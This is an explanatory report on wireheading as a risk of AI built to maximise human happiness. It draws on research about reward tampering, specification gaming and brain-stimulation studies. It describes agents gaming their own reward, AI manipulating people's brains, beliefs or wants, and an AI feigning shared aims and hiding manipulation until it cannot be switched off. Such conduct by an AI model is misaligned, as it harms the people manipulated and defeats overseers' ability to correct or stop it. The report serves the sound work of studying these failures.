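# Wireheading as an outcome of AI that maximises human happiness, and the role of preference change

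## What wireheading is, and the argument that maximising happiness leads to it

Wireheading means producing satisfaction in people by acting directly on their reward system, senses, beliefs or wants, instead of on the conditions of their lives. It matters in AI safety because an instruction that sounds harmless could lead to it. Suppose a company builds a very capable AI and gives it the goal of making people happy. Better medicine and companionship would serve that goal, but so would a drug, a convincing illusion, or a change in what people care about. If those are easier, an AI built only to raise total happiness will use them.

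In the narrow sense, wireheading means using an electrode in the brain to deliver pleasure on demand. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness* notes that the term has since widened to include drugs, and the forum LessWrong also records a broader sense, which covers anything that maximises good feeling while leaving out what people value. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) goes further and includes caffeine, exam cheating and counterfeit money, because in each case someone gets the reward without doing the work that normally earns it. Under a definition this wide, much wireheading is harmless and some may do good, but people are alarmed by the idea of a whole life devoted to this way of getting reward, cut off from the world and content to be so.

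The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction, which took the idea from laboratory experiments. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electric current to the brain. Larry Niven's 1969 novella "The Organleggers" imagined humans with the same habit. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) describes its "current" addicts as having a cylinder called a droud in their skulls. The term may be slightly newer than the novella. A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* looked through the 1969 story and found only "current addiction", but found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gave no page.

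### Wireheading of people and wireheading of machines

AI researchers more often use the word for something a machine does to itself. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to maximise the total reward. The reward function calculates that number from the state of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would track the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. Agent wireheading is when an AI tampers with its own reward signal or inputs so that the observed reward rises whether or not the task gets done. The agent can rewrite the reward function or corrupt the information that the function receives.

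An early case dates from around 1980. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could edit its own rules for judging success. Yampolskiy relates that on some mornings Lenat found the program had rated "making no errors at all" as highly as making discoveries, and had then done nothing for the rest of the night.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, deliberately produced wireheading. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grader, accuracy reached about 0.20. Part of the gap between reward and accuracy was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose grades had no effect on reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

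An easy source of satisfaction can keep an agent from learning a task even when completing the task would earn more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three "needs" that built up over time, a reward for relieving them, and a task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Some agents also had a button that reset all the needs at once. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button but in only 2 of 80 with it, although the highest-scoring strategy was to press the button once or twice and then solve the task. The behaviour of the agents with the button stayed close to random, so this was more a failure to learn than the discovery of an exploit. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in every run.

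Agent wireheading, in which an AI hijacks its own reward, doesn't involve doing anything to humans, and preventing it would not stop an AI from wireheading people. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) sets agent wireheading aside and considers a future AI whose goals refer to states of the world. Such an AI gains nothing by faking its own readings, but if its goal is that people are satisfied, it can still achieve that by acting directly on their brains. AISafety.info makes the same distinction, and its example of human wireheading is an AI that doses everyone with heroin.

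The two kinds overlap when an AI's reward comes from people. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) points out that an agent rewarded through human feedback may have an incentive to "hack" the human. Everitt and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". If he is right, and the algorithms were meant to serve useful content, they are already tampering with their reward by influencing their users.

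### Three routes to satisfaction

One way for an AI to maximise human happiness is to stimulate the brain's reward system. Muehlhauser and Helm use an account of pleasure in which a sensation is pleasant only when certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to it. An AI with advanced drugs or neurosurgery could apply the maximum gloss to everything a person senses, or to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

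An AI can also replace the evidence a person receives about the world. People judge the world as it appears to them, so fake sales figures and fan letters would please a novelist as much as real ones, as long as she never found out. In the technical literature, a delusion box is a mechanism that rewrites an agent's observations before they reach it, and the term extends to one that rewrites a person's.

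The remaining route is to change what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training, however, rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. It soothes her. Alice goes on eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. (In practice the routes overlap. If the assistant calms Alice by playing down the medical risks, it is working on her evidence as well as her wants.)

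### Optimisers, proxies and theories of wellbeing

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve a goal. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence", because "intelligence" suggests a person with good sense, and the argument requires only that the machine be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. Researchers often use a reward function to represent a person's preferences also, so "reward function" can mean either the rule that scores the machine or a mathematical model of what a person wants.

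An AI has no direct access to happiness, so it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its designers care about, such as survey answers, clicks or activity in some part of the brain. The AI Safety Book describes one such proxy, a "wellbeing function" trained on human ratings to score written scenarios. Touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger, a challenge that Amazon's Alexa once proposed to a ten-year-old girl, scores −6. Pulling the lever in a trolley problem, so that the train hits one person instead of three, scores −4.6, and not pulling it scores −7.9. The book suggests using such a function as a filter that penalises actions scoring below a threshold. This is much milder than maximising the function, because a filter gives an AI no reason to push anyone's score as high as possible.

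Philosophers have long debated what the proxy ought to stand for. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

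Which of the three routes count as success depends on the theory of wellbeing. For a strict hedonist all three can, because all three can produce pleasure. On a desire theory, the electrode and the forged letter fail if satisfying a desire means that the thing desired really happens, because neither gives the novelist the readers she wants. Muehlhauser and Helm adopt that meaning, but changing her wants still succeeds under it: if she comes to want only what she already has, her desires are in fact satisfied. On an objective list theory, none of the three routes supplies friendship or knowledge, which is why the AI Safety Book offers that theory as an alternative that prevents wireheading. However, this protection depends on how the AI measures those goods. An AI that scores friendship by asking people whether they have friends can raise the score by giving them imaginary ones.

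### The argument in four premises

1. The AI maximises a quantity that records people's satisfaction.
2. With enough power, acting on brains, evidence or wants raises that quantity more cheaply than improving lives does.
3. People's present objection does not stop the AI, because the AI can change the objection too, and the changed people approve.
4. Once changed, people do not change back.

The conclusion is the convergence claim: many different happiness objectives, pursued with enough power, all end in wireheading.

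Whether premise 1 holds depends partly on what designers choose to build. They might build an AI that stops at "good enough", or one that is not allowed to influence preferences. The section on objectives and limits covers whether such designs work, and the section on systems trained on engagement and approval covers how far deployed AI already fits the premise.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Muehlhauser and Helm think that an AI maximising satisfied desires would probably score higher by rewiring people to be fulfilled while lying quietly on the ground than by running a planet-wide utopia. They reason that no possible world caters to all of a person's preferences, because those preferences are incoherent, and that different people's preferences conflict. Africa and Ting prove a parallel result for agent wireheading. If the top reward is 1, manipulation always earns it, and honest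 work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1, then manipulating now beats working now by at least 1 − *r*, however much weight the agent gives to the future. The proof makes strong assumptions: manipulation is available in every situation, requires no extra resources and never falls short of the maximum. These assumptions may not hold for human beings. The next section compares the resources that wireheading and its alternatives require in general, and the three after it cover electrodes, illusions and altered wants in turn.

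Premise 3 responds to the objection that nearly everybody would refuse such a life. Yampolskiy grants that people strongly prefer changing the world to fit their values over changing their values to fit the world, but adds that "this preference itself could be modified". A toy model by Carroll and colleagues shows how little an objection can count. In the model, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want to see but would want to see once he believed them. The AI's objective is real-time reward, which scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob does not want it, and each later one scores +100 because his preferences have changed. After three steps the total is +100, since Bob's original objection lowered the score only at the first step.

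That arithmetic assumes Bob cannot switch the machine off before the first exposure. Muehlhauser and Helm make the same assumption in their main thought experiment, which features an unstoppable genie. A present objection has force against a weaker system, because people can unplug it or stop using it. Carroll and colleagues also raise a moral question: if Alice's final self endorses what the assistant did, but her earlier self might have found it horrifying, does the assistant still count as aligned? People deciding whether to build a maximiser need an answer, even though the maximiser can proceed without one. This report discusses the question in its sections on whose preferences count and on refusal before the change versus approval after it.

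Premise 4 needs separate support, because contentment removes only one motive for going back. People also tire of things and change without planning to. The section on repeated preference change examines whether wireheading is an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but does not leave.

### Three meanings of "convergent"

The most modest reading of the argument's conclusion is that wireheading is the likely result of one particular objective, such as maximising the pleasure of living humans. The first three premises would establish this even if they held only for that objective.

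Many simple objectives go wrong, but there is less support for the broader reading of the argument, in which they all lead to wireheading and rewording the instruction would not help. Muehlhauser and Helm work through several objectives, and all of them end badly, but not always in wireheading. An AI told to minimise suffering kills everyone painlessly, which leaves nobody to be content. An AI told to maximise pleasure wherever it occurs may fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running one blissful experience in a loop, and no longer need humans. An objective leads to wireheading only if it keeps people alive and counts their satisfaction in particular.

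"Convergent" can also mean stable once reached, as in premise 4. This is independent of the other two meanings, since an outcome might be rare but permanent. Bob's changed preferences last only while the AI keeps acting on him. In the model, he returns to his natural preferences as soon as it leaves him alone, but under real-time reward the AI's best move is to keep acting on him until near the very end.

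## Why raising a measure of happiness can be cheaper than improving lives

Researchers have proposed building the kind of AI that premise 1 describes. An early example is *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a magazine column by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he pictured a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build that recogniser into more capable machines as the source of reward, so that people's happiness reinforced whatever the machines were doing. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and those predictions would count as reward too.

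Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the average goes up if unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each of her children, but he gave no formula for valuing people this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a drug he called "euphoride" or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's goal. He argued that the plan would seem to work until the AI had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so its model of the world would link happiness with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He wrote that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of drugging her or replacing her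 with a doll and a tape recording. But this comparison assumes that the machine would come to care about the person behind the voice, as a husband does. A machine with an accurate model of the world would also predict that a drug can produce the same sound.

By 2006 Yudkowsky's example had become a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a real face. Yudkowsky argued that the problem affected supervised learning and reinforcement in general, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated any general problem.

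Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) then separated two arguments that the smiley-face example had combined. One is about learning from examples. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits a training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats as well as a rule that excludes them. The examples alone therefore don't determine which rule the AI learns, which also depends on how it generalises.

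The other argument assumes that Hibbard's smile detector works perfectly. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has advanced nanotechnology, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies of it.

Hibbard's position on the first argument has held up fairly well, since current image models easily tell a drawn smiley from a human face. The second argument doesn't assume that the AI makes a mistake, and Hibbard eventually accepted a version of it. By 2008 he had refined his target to "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that an AI with this target would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and called the dispute over smiley faces moot. This outcome is closer to wireheading than Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces, because the modified humans are alive and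 satisfied.

### Bostrom's electrodes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these examples into a general warning about "perverse instantiation", in which an AI achieves its goal as written but in a way its programmers never considered. John Danaher retold Bostrom's main series of examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2014. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it from interfering directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and runs them on a permanent "bliss loop".

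Defining happiness more carefully in words doesn't solve the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that no programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term, so a definition must ultimately be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Explaining happiness through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or fulfilment, only adds more terms to define. With machine learning, programmers don't have to write the definition by hand, but they then depend on examples, so Yudkowsky's first argument applies.

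Danaher was unsure how much weight such stories deserve. He wrote that outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable once a superintelligence exists. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that failures of this kind require a great deal of success first, because someone must build an unprecedentedly capable AI.

Bostrom's sequence shows that electrodes fit the instruction. It doesn't show that they cost less than the alternatives, which is what premise 2 requires. One reason to expect that they would comes from a calculation in the AI Safety Book. If a psychological moment lasts about three seconds, a seventy-year life contains roughly half a billion waking moments. An AI that improves lives has to arrange circumstances that make those moments good, while a single implant could cover all of them. (Brain surgery on eight billion people would be expensive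 as well.)

### Silver and Sutton's reward scheme

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that systems trained on human data will not become superhuman at many important tasks, because human raters can't reward strategies they fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which are signals that arise from an action's consequences. For instance, a user might report whether a cake was tasty, instead of an expert judging the recipe in advance. Their list of more than twenty possible signals includes profit, exam results, likes and "pleasure/pain".

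Silver and Sutton accept that no single signal suits a general assistant, so they sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks for better fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects or combines the signals. Silver and Sutton don't propose an AI that maximises pleasure, but a footnote in their paper offers a second reading of the scheme, in which human feedback is the agent's overall objective and the lower-level reward is a means of maximising it. On that reading, the scheme closely matches premise 1.

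Silver now has the money to pursue reinforcement learning on a large scale. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026, the largest ever in Europe. The company's mission is to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026), but it may not use the reward scheme from the 2025 paper.

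In a podcast, Silver discusses an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He suggests that an AI whose overall goal was human wellbeing would notice people's distress once it made too many paperclips and would change course, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. Such feedback is a reasonable defence against paperclips, because people would be upset about losing their homes to them, but wireheading causes no such distress. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, quotes the podcast in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He thinks Silver's scheme would fail because the AI could score higher by "forcing or modifying the humans to give more happiness signals".

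Byrnes treats this as one case of specification gaming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines specification gaming as finding unexpected ways to maximise an objective that satisfy the instructions but violate the intentions behind them. In Byrnes's other examples, an AI rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

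Byrnes isn't reassured by the upper level of the scheme, which he pictures as two buttons, "good" and "bad", that train a small system to choose weights on a hundred real-world measurements. He argues that a clever way of choosing weights doesn't help if every choice produces dangerous behaviour, and he calls the space of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes responded with a thread. The paper says only that the scheme is one approach that "may" work.

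Byrnes's argument depends heavily on the claim that an AI could cheat on every signal. He shows how it could cheat on several signals individually, and challenges Silver and Sutton to write a reward function that he can't break. But a combination of signals can be harder to cheat than any one of them, since a paint shaker can drive up the count on a step counter but doesn't change the reading on a heart-rate monitor. A sufficiently capable AI could presumably fake both readings, so the disagreement is partly about how much power the AI has.

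Even if Byrnes is right about the danger, he expects an AI that is callously indifferent to whether humans live or die, not a world of contented people. One of his reasons also counts against premise 1. A trained agent plans using its own learned estimate of what is valuable, which can differ from the reward its designers wrote. Similarly, many people refuse a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicted. An AI trained on happiness signals might therefore pursue something other than happiness.

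### A budget with two uses

A small calculation shows when manipulation becomes the better buy. Suppose an AI has a budget to spend on raising a happiness score. It spends *x* on real improvements, such as medicine and housing, and *y* on direct manipulation:

score = 10·ln(1 + *x*) + 0.5·*y*, where *x* + *y* is the budget

Suppose, purely for illustration, that spending *x* units on real improvement adds 10 ln(1 + *x*) points to measured happiness, where ln is the natural logarithm, and that each unit spent on manipulation adds 0.5 points. The first unit of real improvement adds about 6.9 points, so an AI with a small budget has no reason to manipulate anyone. But real improvement has diminishing returns. After the AI has spent *x* on it, further spending adds points at a rate of 10/(1 + *x*) per unit, which falls to 0.5 when *x* reaches 19. From then on, every extra unit goes to manipulation.

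| Budget | Real improvement | Manipulation | Share spent on manipulation | Score | Score with real improvement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 19 | 19 | 0 | 0% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 19 | 81 | 81% | 70.5 | 46.2 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 981 | 98% | 520.5 | 69.1 |

Engineers who tested this AI at a budget of 15 would see nothing wrong, though its objective would be the same at 1,000. Yudkowsky makes this point about an AI that seems to work in its childhood. Byrnes makes a similar point about what he calls the usual debugging loop, in which engineers switch off a misbehaving agent, adjust its reward and try again. He expects the loop to work until an agent can plan to avoid being switched off.

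The example is less bleak than the percentages make it look, because people keep all 19 units of real improvement even at the largest budget. The AI would abandon those improvements only if the two kinds of spending interfered with each other. That might happen if a person in constant bliss scored no higher for having a good job, since the AI would then gain nothing by providing one. The formula leaves out this possibility because it adds the two terms together.

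The result depends most on real improvement having diminishing returns while manipulation has constant returns. If manipulation starts at the same 0.5 points per unit but also has diminishing returns, adding 0.5·ln(1 + *y*), its share of the budget is 3.9% at a budget of 100 and 4.7% at 1,000, and it never reaches 5%. If real improvement instead has a constant return of more than 0.5 per unit, the AI never manipulates. Diminishing returns to real improvement are plausible because people get used to comforts. Constant returns to manipulation are plausible for a while, since the billionth electrode might add as much to the score as the first, but they would probably end once everyone had an electrode.

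That suggests capping how much manipulation can add to the score. If the cap is 20 points, the AI stops manipulating after spending 40 units and puts the rest into real improvement. Manipulation then takes 40% of a budget of 100 and 4% of a budget of 1,000. A cap on the whole score, like the top mark on a survey, still leaves an AI that is short of resources with a reason to manipulate. If the maximum is 50, an AI that uses both methods reaches it with about 59 units, whereas one that uses only real improvement needs about 147. Real improvement alone takes the fewest units only if the maximum is below about 30.

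A large enough penalty can prevent manipulation. If the AI loses 0.4 points for each unit of manipulation, its net gain per unit is 0.1, and manipulation starts at a budget of 99 instead of 19. Manipulation then takes up 1% of a budget of 100 but 90% of a budget of 1,000. A penalty above 0.5 points per unit stops manipulation at any budget. A fixed penalty of 50 points, regardless of how much the AI manipulates, deters it only up to a budget of about 161. Above that, the AI scores higher by manipulating despite the penalty. Any penalty applies only to manipulation that somebody detects, which gives the AI a reason to hide it.

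So premise 2 isn't true of every powerful optimiser. Whether it holds for a particular one depends on how fast the returns to real improvement and to manipulation fall, and on what limits the designers impose. Nobody has measured those returns for an AI far more capable than today's.

### What different targets reward

The easiest form of manipulation also depends on what the AI measures. The table compares four targets using arguments about incentives. Nobody has estimated the resources each form of manipulation would require.

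| Target | What raises the score | Likely cheapest way to maximise it | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pleasure | Pleasant sensations, or the brain activity that accompanies them | Run electrodes or drugs without a break | Wireheading, if the target requires living people |
| Reported satisfaction | Ratings, survey answers, happy faces and voices | Fake the reports, or force people to give them | They may be miserable |
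| Choices | People picking what the AI offers | Hide or remove the alternatives | They may dislike everything on offer |
| Satisfied preferences | A match between the world and what people want | Change what people want | Wireheading through altered wants |

The first row has a condition because pleasure may not require people, as with the tiny blissful digital minds mentioned earlier. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* describes Bostrom's biological version, in which an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure fills vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keeps them supplied with bliss-inducing chemicals. The row also depends on whether stimulation actually produces pleasure, which the next section examines.

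The middle rows are evidence against the convergence claim. An AI that maximises survey scores has no reason to make anyone content if threats or forged answers raise the scores more easily, and Byrnes includes forced feedback among his examples. Choices are no more reliable than survey scores. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but a person with only one option will choose it whether or not they want it.

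An obvious fix is to require several measures to agree. This would make many tricks harder, because an AI that forged survey answers would fail a check on brain activity, and so would frightened people. But if the AI thoroughly altered someone's brain or wants, that person could pass every test in the table, because they would feel pleasure, say so, choose the same life again and have what they want. Better measurement can therefore remove the cruder failures and leave wireheading as the easiest method that still works.

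### Would the AI know what people meant?

Many people react to these stories as Hibbard did in 2006, objecting that a machine that intelligent could hardly misunderstand such a simple request. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* takes this to be what most laypeople think. Language models have strengthened the objection. If asked whether a lifetime on a bliss-inducing drip is what people mean by happiness, a language model will explain why most people would say no. No machine could do that when Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing. It now seems likely that AI systems will understand the request long before they have the power to rewire anyone's brain.

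Bostrom had already allowed for this in a passage that Danaher quotes, where the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its final goal is to make people happy, so what people meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. It might even study what they meant so that it can pretend to share their aim until nobody can switch it off. The Future of Life Institute (2017) likewise lists making an AI learn human goals and making it adopt them as separate unsolved problems. Both points rest on the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

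In an example from Byrnes, you see a man called Ahmed who wants ice cream, stands in a queue and gets it after a few minutes. This tells you how to get ice cream, but it gives you no reason to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people are a little more suggestible than that, because they have an innate drive to fit in and to copy people they admire. Byrnes thinks this drive leads them to expect that a machine which understands people will also care about them.

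The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together. It doesn't cover how often a given kind of training will combine them, and language models differ in this respect from the agents in most of these stories. A language model first learns to predict human text, then uses the same predictions to write, so if it has learned what a considerate person would say next, it tends to say it. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence in favour of today's models, but he doesn't think it carries over to agents that learn mainly by trial and error, because they use separate processes to predict what a person will do and to choose their own actions.

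Language models are also moving towards that second type as companies add more reinforcement learning. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that this was already producing small but increasing amounts of ruthless behaviour. He worried about later systems that depend far more on reinforcement learning. The dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model of that year, didn't alarm him, and he told a commenter that companies would probably correct it soon without new ideas. The section on systems trained on engagement and approval covers what deployed models have done since.

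So understanding a goal doesn't make a system pursue it, but designers could use that understanding by having a language model read each of the AI's plans and subtract points from any that people would object to. In the budget example, this penalizes manipulation. If the model catches every case and subtracts more than 0.5 points per unit, the AI won't manipulate people's brains.

But the language model's verdict then becomes the proxy, and an AI that gains from a favourable verdict will look for plans that the model misjudges. It may find them in situations unlike anything in the model's training. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2008 about a revision Hibbard made in 2004, in which expressions of human agreement would help to define happiness. He predicted that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" If the verdict depends on whether people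 would object, the test must also specify when they would be asked, since an AI that can change what people want can change their answer.

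## Direct stimulation of the brain's reward system

Bostrom's AI makes people happy by putting electrodes in the brain's "pleasure centres", a phrase Olds used in the title of a 1956 magazine article about his experiments with rats. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, psychologists of the 1950s took reinforcement to mean reward and reward to mean pleasure, so they assumed that a rat that kept pressing a lever was enjoying itself. If they were right, biology supports premise 2 well, because a tiny current in the right place produces a great deal of pleasure. Many neuroscientists now doubt that pleasure kept the rats pressing.

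### Olds and Milner's rats

Olds made the discovery by accident when he aimed an electrode at a part of the brainstem that controls sleep and arousal, and missed. In a passage reprinted on HedWeb's *James Olds*, he describes giving the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it entered one corner of a large box. The rat kept going back. The next day he lured it to a different corner within five minutes by rewarding each step in that direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. It ran halfway down the right arm, where the current came on, and never went as far as the food.

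For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner let rats switch on a current to electrodes in their brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that each rat had a lever that worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, and the researchers recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed it. With the electrode in some places, rats pressed far more often when the lever worked. In other places the current made them avoid the lever, and in many it made no difference.

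Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives hourly rates for different electrode sites.

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any site, no current (after the first hour) | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | around 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Olds wondered whether being in a small box simply made rats press compulsively, so he also tested them in a maze. Rats learned the route to the current almost as quickly as other rats learned the route to food. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one but only 12 seconds on day four, when they had received no current since the day before. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they endured far more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to reach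 food.

David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, describes the popular stereotype of a rat that presses a lever 7,000 times an hour until it dies of self-neglect (*Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, 2026). The stereotype combines results from different rats. The figure of 7,000 is the peak rate at one midbrain site. The rat in Olds's marathon test had its electrode in the hypothalamus and pressed about 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept and started again.

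Rats starved in a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy. Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, explains that the rats could get food only in the chamber with the lever, and pressed it for brain stimulation instead of eating. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, write that the experiment used an unusual schedule of food deprivation, and that later researchers got similar results when they replaced the brain stimulation with other novel or stressful signals.

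Furlanetti and colleagues then stimulated twelve rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food always available. The electrodes were in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that connects the midbrain with the forebrain, where stimulation produces some of the most vigorous lever-pressing. The rats lost 4 to 6% of their weight and regained it while the current was still on. Their activity roughly quadrupled on the first day, but most of the increase soon faded. The experiment shows that an animal can live with constant stimulation of its reward system and go on eating. It doesn't show that unlimited access to a lever is safe, because these rats had no lever and the researchers kept the current below the level that caused side effects such as hyperactivity.

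Rats also don't always want the strongest current available. In a 1959 experiment by Larry Stein and Oakley Ray, pressing either of two levers gave a pulse, but one lever also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows two rats switching between the levers for hours and keeping the current within a narrow range. A stronger current reaches more cells, and Olds found that some cells near rewarding sites have the opposite effect.

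### Stimulation in people

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. In an interview on HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, he claimed that stimulating the septal area, near the front of the brain, stopped violent patients' rages and relieved the pain of cancer. Baumeister (2000) observes in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that accounts of this work were nearly all favourable for almost twenty years. Sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

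Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man whom he tried to make heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* dates the attempt to 1970, when American psychiatry still listed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation". Charles Moan and Heath (1972) reported in *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* that the man pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, seemed euphoric, and protested when staff disconnected him. His case is one of the main sources for the idea that people with electrodes feel bliss. But he was a psychiatric patient, and the only account of what he felt comes from his doctors, who badly wanted the treatment to work.

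*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's 1963 report on two patients, had already concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the men kept pressing the button because each pulse nearly brought back a memory he could never quite grasp.

*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her relatives to take the device away, then demanded it back.

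This case is awkward for premise 3, which requires people to approve of what the AI has done to them. The woman chose the stimulation thousands of times, but at least sometimes wished that she couldn't.

Deep brain stimulation, in which doctors set the current of an implanted electrode, provides the best evidence that electrodes can also lift mood. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. The higher his doctors set the voltage, the happier he said he was. They settled on a moderate level, and when he later asked for a little more, his doctor refused, whereas an AI that maximised reported happiness would have agreed.

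Results in depression are harder to interpret. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reports that stimulating the medial forebrain bundle has brought many severely depressed patients fast and lasting relief. In published cases, symptoms returned soon after the current stopped and lifted again when it resumed. However, longer randomised trials haven't found a clear difference between real and sham stimulation.

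Stimulation can also change what patients want without anyone intending it. The New York Review of Books mentions reports of thrifty people who became pathological gamblers and ageing patients with an overpowering libido.

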